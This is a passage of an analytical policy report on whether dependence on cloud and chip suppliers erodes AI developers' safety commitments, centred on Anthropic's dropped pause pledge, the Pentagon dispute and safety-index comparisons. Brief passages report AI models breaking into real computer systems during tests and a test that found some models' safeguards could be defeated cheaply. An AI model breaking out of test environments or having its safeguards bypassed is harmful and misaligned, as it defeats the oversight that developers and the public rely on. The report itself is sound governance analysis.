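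Coxon blamed the race between developers. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Mills also quotes him describing what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China. This is partly a criticism of Anthropic's leaders, since he thought such fears could help justify pushing ahead. The published accounts include no complaint about Amazon, Google or any other supplier.

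He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was warning about what the pressure would lead to, so his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments had already eroded. He had worked in the industry for three years but at Anthropic for only four months, and may not have known how managers negotiated with suppliers. But he gave up money to speak, because he left two months before his shares would have vested.

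Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". During the summer, after its models broke into real computer systems during tests, it had also paused some evaluations while it added monitoring. Pausing evaluations is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing training, so this hardly tests the commitment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

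### Classifying the episodes

The first of the standard's three parts, a recognisable form of erosion, is the easiest to meet. Anthropic's record fails mostly on the other two.

| Episode | Form of erosion | Channel | Evidence that suppliers caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export policy, 2025–26 | None found | None | Contradicted by open defiance of Nvidia |
| Requests to weaken SB 1047, 2024 | None, since no promise changed | Anticipation is possible | Weak |
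| SpaceX lease, 2026 | None found | A formal right, if Musk's claim is true | None |
| Longer gap between tests, 2024 | Weaker wording | None identified | None |
| Insider security rule, 2025 | Weaker wording | None identified | None |
| Weights in suppliers' data centres | Possibly a promise not applied | Physical access, without any demand | An outsider's inference |
| Promise to pause, 2026 | Open withdrawal | Fixed payments are possible | Timing and motive only |
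| Coxon's warning, 2026 | None that he had seen | None identified | None; he blamed the race |

Anthropic's stance on chip exports and its promise to pause support different conclusions, partly because a pause would have hurt the company much more. Anthropic could criticise Nvidia and still get chips from Google and Amazon. A second supplier could not have protected it from the effects of a pause, because every supplier would have expected payment while Anthropic's rivals kept training.

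## Ruling out competition, ownership and government as the cause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause shortly before two of its largest compute contracts began. If companies with their own data centres dropped similar promises, this timing is weak evidence that dependence on suppliers was the cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing capacity. Three other large American developers can serve as a comparison. Google DeepMind uses Google's chips and data centres, Meta has built much of its own capacity, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to SpaceX. The division is rough, since Meta also rents from cloud companies, and both Meta and SpaceX rely heavily on Nvidia's chips.

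### How owners and renters compare

The broadest independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

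| Developer | Compute | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Latest framework, as of June 2026 | Pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mostly rented | C+ (2.66) | B- | April 2026 | Weakened |
| OpenAI | Mostly rented | C (2.28) | C+ | April 2025 | Weakened |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's own | C (2.01) | C | April 2026 | In effect voided |
| Meta | Largely its own | D+ (1.32) | C- | April 2026 | Weakened |
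| xAI | Parent's own | F (0.65) | D | August 2025 | No weakening reported |

The two renters came first and second. Their scores average 2.47, against 1.33 for the three owners.

In a narrower test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The test did not include Meta's models.

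These results count against the simplest version of the erosion argument, in which developers that rent compute are less careful than those that own it, but they don't show that renting makes a developer careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and would probably have built a cautious company whoever supplied its chips. The ranking could also be due to chance, since the two renters among the five companies would take the top two places one time in ten even if ownership made no difference. FAR.AI's test adds little evidence because it covers four of the same companies.

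The Index also rewards disclosure. Its reviewers could grade only what companies had published or said in the survey and what journalists had uncovered, and the institute could not verify the companies' claims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against building superintelligence.

#### Who weakened their promises

A company that promised a great deal can withdraw some of its promises and still get the highest grade, so changes in the promises are better evidence of erosion than grades are. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Both renters and two of the three owners had therefore retreated. xAI, the third owner, had less to withdraw. Reviewers found that its framework named nobody with authority to act on its thresholds, which made them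 "effectively non-binding".

Some of the same companies also added commitments. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and models the company uses only internally. Meta added provisions on losing control of a model.

Retreats by both developers that own their compute and those that rent it suggest a shared cause, but the two groups also influence each other. Google DeepMind and Meta published their current frameworks two months after Anthropic dropped its promise. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". If suppliers had pushed Anthropic into that retreat and its rivals had then copied it, a renter's dependence would have weakened the owners' promises too, and comparing the two groups would not reveal that effect.

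### Why an in-house laboratory may be more dependent

Google DeepMind uses data centres owned by its parent and has no contract with an outside supplier to fall back on. Google can cut the laboratory's budget, replace its leaders or release its models over its objections. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Anthropic, by contrast, can sue a supplier that breaks a contract and move some of its work to a competing supplier.

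The Index's reviewers found similar weaknesses in how the owners govern themselves. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases.

So the table may actually compare developers that depend on suppliers with laboratories that depend even more on their parent companies. If so, the owners' lower grades are consistent with dependence doing harm, but also with Google and Meta caring less about safety than Anthropic does.

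A better comparison would be a developer that owned its compute and had no parent. The closest example was xAI before SpaceX bought it in early 2026. It owned a large data centre in Memphis but got a D in the institute's previous edition, in winter 2025, so owning compute evidently isn't enough to make a developer careful.

### Competition

Developers' safety policies take competitors' behavior into account. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI also allowed itself to follow a rival in loosening safeguards.

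Google owned its chips and data centres when it wrote its clause, so a developer can want such a clause without depending on an outside supplier. Anthropic's clause predates nearly all of the compute contracts that might explain it, though Amazon and Google had already invested billions in the company. According to one reviewer for the Index, every developer's rules share the condition that strict application "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

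Owners and renters also took much the same position on a wider pause in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed having the option to slow or stop developing advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three would act only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

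Competition is the best-supported explanation for the weaker pledges, because it was present at every company that weakened one and the companies cite it themselves. But suppliers may also have contributed. A developer with large fixed payments has more to lose when a rival gets ahead, so the same competition could push a developer that rents its compute to weaken its pledges further than one that owns it. Companies may also cite competition because that is less embarrassing than admitting that a delay would cost too much.

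An assessor can check the excuse of competition by asking which rival release the developer was responding to. If the developer relaxed a safeguard when no rival had released a comparably risky model, competition would be a poor explanation. If a law required every developer to hold back, a rival's release would be a weak excuse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the Index as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

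### Customers and shareholders

A developer that relaxes a safety rule to sell more may be responding to pressure from customers, shareholders or a supplier. The simplest way to tell these pressures apart is by what each party could withhold. A customer can take its orders to a rival, a shareholder can sell its shares or refuse to buy more, and a supplier can deliver fewer chips or charge more for the next batch.

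Amazon is both a supplier and a shareholder of Anthropic, so it can apply two kinds of pressure. As a shareholder, it could complain that a delay would reduce the value of its shares, but any other large investor might do the same, even if Anthropic owned all its data centres. Amazon could threaten Anthropic by hinting that new chips might arrive late only because it is a supplier.

Customers can prompt a developer to loosen restrictions without any supplier's involvement. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies so that the agency could use the model for public health work. That was probably sensible, since a disease agency has good reasons to ask about pathogens. But an outsider who saw only that Claude had begun answering questions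 it used to refuse could have mistaken the change for an erosion of Anthropic's safety commitments.

Shareholder pressure on Anthropic should have increased after November 2026, when the public first bought its shares. The policy changes came earlier, in February, so public shareholders can't have caused them, although managers who expected a listing might already have been thinking about future investors.

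### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The best-documented attempt to make a developer give up a safety commitment came from a customer that was also part of the US government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the attempt.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to drop most of them but kept those two.

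On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's leaders until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

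The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says being designated a risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that ended its promise to pause training. The ultimatum can't have caused that change, because Chris Painter of METR had already seen a draft. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about how it could use Claude, which has little to do with when Anthropic would stop training.

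The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will accept a severe penalty to keep some of its restrictions. Like New Zealand in 1985, it accepted the penalty from a government that wanted to make an example of it. But its offer to drop the other restrictions shows that pressure from a customer had some effect, even though the two sides never completed the deal.

It is also hard to know whether the Pentagon observed the limits that Anthropic refused to drop. Anthropic can't enforce them technically and doesn't directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. After reports linked Claude to an American strike in Iran that killed around 120 children, Amodei admitted he did not know how the military had used it, according to the Future of Life Institute. He maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision. Denmark's nuclear ban had a similar weakness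 in Greenland, although Danish leaders could have asked whether it was being observed.

#### What the cloud suppliers did

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. Read literally, Hegseth's order of 27 February barred them from doing business with Anthropic, which would have included renting it compute. A government could therefore exploit a developer's dependence on compute suppliers, even if the suppliers themselves wanted nothing from the developer.

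That did not happen. The Pentagon's formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. After its lawyers reviewed the designation, Microsoft said on 5 March that it would keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon took a similar position the next day. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that some defence contractors told their employees to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI.

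The three suppliers helped Anthropic by treating the ban as narrowly as the letter allowed. They had commercial reasons to do so, because they sold Claude and backed Anthropic. In their reported statements, they addressed access to Claude and took no side on weapons or surveillance. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon a week before any of them spoke, so their reassurance did not cause the refusal, though Anthropic's managers may have expected that reassurance.

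This is modest evidence that dependence on several large suppliers can protect a safety commitment. A small cloud company that relied on military contracts might have dropped Anthropic to avoid risking them.

#### The lawsuits

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, but the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model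 whose workings are opaque. Days before it called Anthropic a threat, it had considered declaring the company essential to national security.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. He also noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had recently disagreed about whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad.

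On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court probably would. Unless the full court changes the result, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling prevents it from imposing the wider boycott.

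The rulings matter for any developer with a safety restriction that the Pentagon dislikes, whether it rents or owns its compute. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. Government contracts explain that change better than compute contracts do, since Google and Meta, which own their compute, made it too.

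### The export order of June 2026

In June, four months after the Pentagon had demanded looser limits on Claude, the US Commerce Department imposed tighter ones. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

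The government was worried about what the models could do in a cyberattack. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model's abilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

An assessor should leave both episodes out of the companies' safety records. Anthropic withheld two models because it had to, but someone who looked only at release dates could think it was showing restraint, and that it weakened its safety commitments when it restored them.

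The order may still be useful evidence about suppliers. For about three weeks Anthropic could not sell its best models, while most of its compute bills continued. A short safety pause would have much the same effect, except that Anthropic would have no government order to cite. Correspondence from those weeks would show whether Amazon, Google or SpaceX pressed Anthropic to resume sales, offered to postpone payments or did nothing.

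### Evidence that would isolate a supplier

Each possible cause should affect a different set of companies at a different time.

| Possible cause | Where commitments should weaken | What the change should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | At owners and renters alike | A rival's release, or signs that one is close |
| Customers or shareholders | At companies with similar customers or investors, whoever supplies their compute | Lost orders, a fundraising round or a fall in the share price |
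| Government | At every company that faces the same demand | An order, a law or a new contract term |
| A supplier | At companies that rely on that supplier, more than at others | Contract talks, a shortage or a late delivery |

The pledges to pause fit the first row best. To put a case in the last row, an assessor would need to find a change that the other causes can't easily explain.

Some safety commitments make it easier than others to separate a supplier's influence from other causes. Shorter testing could have several causes, because releasing a model sooner benefits the developer, its shareholders and its supplier. But when a developer promises to protect a model from a cloud company's own staff, much of the work and expense falls on the cloud company. If a developer dropped that promise during contract talks, while developers with other suppliers kept theirs, the supplier would be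 the most likely cause. Drafts of the contract could settle the matter by showing which side asked for the change.

A supplier that also competes with its customer offers another test. Google and SpaceX might sometimes want Anthropic to release a model after theirs. If one of them asked Anthropic to delay a model, and Anthropic agreed even though its own customers and investors wanted it sooner, the delay would show the supplier's influence, though it might look like caution.

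Kuziemko and Werker could measure the value of a vote because seats on the UN Security Council change hands for reasons that have little to do with aid. The equivalent here would be a sudden change in a developer's dependence on its suppliers that had nothing to do with safety. One could come in 2027, when SpaceX will be free to take back the capacity it leases to Anthropic. If SpaceX does so because it needs the machines for its own models, an assessor could compare how long Anthropic tests its models before and after, and whether OpenAI's testing changes over the same months. Anthropic would have to rely more on its remaining suppliers, while OpenAI would face much the same competition and the same government without losing that capacity. This comparison could still mislead, because a developer short of compute might cut its tests simply to save chips. The assessor would therefore also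 need to check whether Anthropic weakened promises that take no compute to keep.

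## Where the comparison with client states fails

If SpaceX wants its machines back from Anthropic in 2027, it will have to give 90 days' notice, and Anthropic could sue if it didn't. Ukraine got no such notice when the United States stopped sharing intelligence in March 2025, and no court could have ordered the United States to resume. This difference in legal protection is one of seven that affect how far the record of client states applies to AI developers.

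| Difference | Effect on erosion at developers, compared with states |
|---|---|
| Courts enforce contracts | Less likely through threats, more likely through fixed payments |
| Suppliers own shares in the developer and compete with it | Somewhat more likely |
| A developer can have several patrons | Less likely when only one supplier makes a demand |
| A developer can be bought or go bankrupt | More likely if its finances are weak |
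| Staff can leave within days | Faster, in either direction |
| A government stands above both parties | Less likely for promises the law requires, more likely for promises the government dislikes |
| A developer can rewrite its own safety framework | More likely, but easier to see |

### Contracts and courts

A cloud company that stopped serving Anthropic because it disliked a safety test would be breaking its contract and might owe billions of dollars in damages. This lowers the chance of a cut-off (p in the earlier inequality). But a lawsuit can take years, and Anthropic would need replacement chips much sooner. The supplier could also lawfully refuse to sell Anthropic more capacity. A developer that needs more compute every year would take that threat seriously, so any pressure is likely to come during negotiations over a renewal or a new order.

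The same courts hold the developer to its payments, whereas client states have sometimes escaped theirs. In 2014, Russia wrote off about 90 percent of the $35 billion that Cuba owed from Soviet times. Anthropic can't expect similar relief from Google. Enforceable contracts therefore protect a developer that wants to keep testing its models, but make it harder for the developer to stop training them.

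### Shareholders, rivals and second patrons

Patron states seldom receive a fixed share of a client's income. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described terms that would give Microsoft 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would then earn less whenever OpenAI delayed a successful product. A supplier that owns shares in a developer also has an interest in the developer's growth, so it is more likely to encourage fast releases than to threaten to cut off computing power.

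Competition between supplier and developer can support safety commitments or weaken them. A supplier may be glad to see a rival hold back a model. But Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also have their own models to sell, so they need a developer's cooperation less than Washington needed Kabul's. Suppliers' financial and competitive ties to developers probably make the erosion of commitments somewhat more likely, because a shareholder always gains from a developer's growth, while a competitor only sometimes gains from its restraint.

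Many client states had one realistic protector, whereas Anthropic could refuse a demand from one of its five large suppliers and keep most of its capacity. However, Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that apparently separate products may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. For example, Microsoft and SpaceX both provide Anthropic with Nvidia processors, so a dispute with Nvidia could affect Anthropic's future supply from both.

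### Sale, bankruptcy and resignation

A company that runs out of money may disappear, whereas most governments that do so keep their territory and their voters. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive of the AI developer Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and what remained of Inflection stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Client states can also collapse, as South Vietnam did in April 1975 after the US Congress had cut its military aid.

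A developer's safety policy may not survive a sale or bankruptcy. A buyer can replace the policy unless a contract or law prevents it, and creditors may want to sell a bankrupt developer's models to the highest bidder. Managers of a struggling developer can therefore argue that they must relax one promise now to keep any later. Defenders of Finland's policy toward Moscow made a similar argument for giving way. Anthropic currently has too much cash to make this argument plausibly.

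Employees can leave a developer much more easily than citizens can leave a country. A developer that broke an important promise could lose researchers it can't replace, which gives it a reason to keep its word. But Albert Hirschman, whose work on trade and power began this line of research, later argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses its strongest critics. Each resignation over safety may leave fewer colleagues to resist the next change, and a developer can lose the staff who would defend a safety promise in weeks. People who leave can also start again elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did. It is hard to say whether the threat of resignations protects safety promises more than the resignations weaken them.

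### Governments and safety frameworks

No higher authority governed the United States and Denmark, whereas AI developers and their American suppliers must obey American law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer can't safely drop a report that the law requires, even if a supplier wants it to. Laws of this kind give much less protection to a promise to pause.

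The government can also want a developer to drop a safety promise, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. During that dispute, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed agreements on military uses of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The government is a powerful customer of these suppliers, which might pass its pressure on to a developer even if they had no opinion about the safety rule.

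Developers can change their safety frameworks much more easily than Palau could change its constitution. Palau's leaders needed more than a decade of referendums to weaken the nuclear ban, whereas a company's board can approve a new policy in one meeting. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change within 30 days and explain it, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

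Danish and Japanese leaders had a strong reason to leave their official promises unchanged, since dropping them publicly would have caused a political crisis. A developer usually faces milder consequences for changing its safety commitments, so it has less need to keep the old wording and ignore it. This makes the commitments more likely to weaken, but also makes the weakening easier to see. Comparing versions of a safety framework should therefore reveal more than comparing the official policies of Denmark or Japan would have.

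### Whether suppliers oppose safety commitments

The argument that dependence erodes safety commitments assumes that suppliers want developers to promise less. Some suppliers have publicly asked for stricter rules.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has gone furthest in seeking regulation. In October 2026 he called for global regulation, including an emergency brake for AI and incident reporting (Revell, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, 2026). On 8 December he asked for a law requiring safety tests for the most advanced models (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI*, 2026). Microsoft also wanted the law to include a power to pause deployments (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026).

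Microsoft's support for the law is more than a general statement in favor of safety, because a pause could hurt its own sales. But the law would bind its competitors too, so Microsoft risks much less by supporting it than by restraining itself alone. Microsoft's conduct has also been less careful than its proposals, as its early test of GPT-4 in India showed.

Google, Nvidia and SpaceX have made a milder commitment. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu lists the signatory as xAI, SpaceX's AI business. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super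 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it legally binding too.

Signing required little of the three suppliers. The published accounts describe how each company should control its own AI, but mention no duty to check customers or to stop supplying careless ones. The accord is reasonable evidence that these suppliers don't object to audits, but not that they would accept a long pause by a developer that buys their chips.

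### Cloud companies as enforcers

Some researchers want suppliers to enforce safety rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare cloud companies with banks, which have to identify their customers and act against illegal payments. They propose four jobs for cloud companies:

- protect AI models from theft
- keep records of who uses large amounts of compute
- check that customers are doing what they have reported
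- limit or cut off compute for customers that break the rules.

Under such a system, a cloud company might refuse to start a very large training run until the developer proved it had government approval. The cloud company could also put safety conditions in its terms of service without waiting for a law. A developer's dependence would then strengthen its restraint, as South Korea's did when Washington opposed the South Korean reprocessing plant.

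How well this would work depends on what a cloud company can see. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies can probably tell when a customer is training a very large model, and can estimate how much compute it has used. They would have to look at the customer's code or data to tell whether it ran a particular safety test, although new privacy technology might eventually remove that need.

Suppliers are therefore best able to enforce limits on the size of training runs, but such limits would reduce their sales. They have less reason to resist testing requirements, since tests also use compute, though they can't easily check whether a developer has complied.

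Heim and colleagues also warn about suppliers with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft's ties to OpenAI or Amazon's to Anthropic. Both sides gain from rapid progress, which gives them "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The proposed remedies include outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly legal limits on such partnerships.

#### What governments have adopted

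The United States has adopted only a small part of this plan. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered rules that would make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed version in January 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. In March 2025 AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

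In November 2026 the department adopted a rule with a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

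To comply, a data centre's operator has to know where its large customers are headquartered, but not whether they test their models. In December, Smith was still asking Congress for a broader duty to screen customers and report suspicious behaviour.

#### The interest in selling compute

Cloud companies earn more as people use more AI, so they have a reason to increase demand. The AI Now Institute argues that this holds whether compute stays scarce, which gives these companies control of the supply, or models become more efficient, which lets them serve more customers at lower cost.

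Even a safety proposal can serve that interest. Smith recommended customer screening partly to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Screening might reassure politicians who would otherwise restrict these models. The News International notes that such models create demand for cloud capacity beyond a few large developers. Smith may well believe in the safety case too, and either motive would lead to the same proposal.

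So suppliers probably support or tolerate tests, audits and incident reports, but they have good reason to dislike long pauses and limits on training. If dependence on suppliers erodes safety commitments, the commitments to long pauses and training limits should weaken first.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

A cloud company that enforced safety rules would be checking its own paying customers. Auditors are in the same position, because the companies they audit pay them.

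The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. The fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered greatly to the firm's Houston office. In 2001 Andersen removed one of its accounting experts from the Enron account after Enron complained about him. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

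Most auditors don't behave like this. Reynolds and Francis (2001) found that local offices of the largest American accounting firms, if anything, reported more cautiously on their most important clients. A likely reason is that a scandal at a big client would damage the firm more. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010) found that individual auditors in China were more lenient towards important clients from 1995 to 2000, but stricter with them from 2001 to 2004, after reforms had improved protection for investors.

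If a court could impose heavy damages on a supplier for ignoring a dangerous training run, the supplier might watch its largest customers most closely. The record of client states offers no evidence that legal liability can reverse the effect of dependence in this way.

The Enron case also suggests looking at the people whose income depends on the customer. Anthropic provides only a small share of Alphabet's revenue, but its business presumably matters far more to the managers who sell Google's chips.

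The international ethics code for accountants generally requires a firm to stop auditing a listed company that has supplied more than 15 percent of the firm's fees for five years in a row. Anthropic reportedly accounts for more than twice that share of SpaceX's revenue, so by the accountants' standard SpaceX would be a poor choice to police Anthropic for long.

### Biotechnology firms and drug companies

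Small biotechnology firms resemble AI developers more closely than client states do. These firms need money from much larger drug companies, which may also compete with them, and they sign contracts that settle who controls the research.

Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, studied 200 contracts of this kind and recorded which partner received each of 25 important rights, such as control over manufacturing. Firms with less money gave up more of these rights. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) later found that when stock market finance was scarce, new alliances tended to give the larger partner most of the control. Those alliances were less successful than others, and the partners were more likely to renegotiate them once finance recovered.

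If AI developers follow the biotechnology pattern in these studies, they will concede more when they are short of money and try to reverse those concessions when they can. The record of client states gives less reason to expect a quick reversal, since Kuwait's 1899 agreement with Britain lasted until 1961. OpenAI partly fits the biotechnology pattern. It gave Microsoft a veto over mergers in 2019, when it had few other ways to raise so much money, and negotiated looser terms once it had more investors. But it gave up much of the AGI clause in the same negotiations, so its stronger bargaining position did not produce better safety terms.

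Anthropic's stock market listing has left it with plenty of cash, so its next compute contracts will be a good test. If those contracts still have no exception for safety delays, a shortage of money won't be a convincing excuse.

The biotechnology studies concern commercial control, so they provide limited evidence about safety. A drug company and its partner could bargain over who ran a clinical trial, but neither could sell a new drug in the United States without Food and Drug Administration approval. No American law yet requires similar approval for every advanced AI model, so a developer and its supplier have more freedom to bargain over safety.

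### Which parts of the state record survive

The numbers from the client-state record apply least well to AI developers. Elias's compliance rates come from wartime governments that had no enforceable supply contracts, and some of them were fighting for survival. The estimated effects of aid on United Nations votes are no better a guide, for the reasons already given. The cut-offs in Ukraine and Abkhazia are useful mainly for judging contracts like SpaceX's, which the supplier will soon be able to end at short notice.

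Finland's experience applies better. Its politicians and publishers avoided what they guessed Moscow would dislike, and no supply contract can stop a developer's managers from doing the same for a supplier. Such guessing may matter even more for developers than for states, because an open threat could end up as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives a careful supplier a reason to leave its wishes unstated.

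US tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear programme also remains a good guide to suppliers with mixed motives. Microsoft wants both safety tests and cloud sales, and we can't tell from its speeches which it would give up if the two conflicted.

Elias's explanation of leverage carries over to AI developers and their compute suppliers better than the compliance rates do. It applies directly to a cloud company that already has the right to sell a developer's model.

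Citizens could enforce the nuclear ban in court in Palau but not in Denmark, and that difference still matters for AI developers. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about that much every half hour. The attorney general would also have to discover the violation first, and a developer's unpublished test results may be as hard for outsiders to see as the weapons at Thule were.
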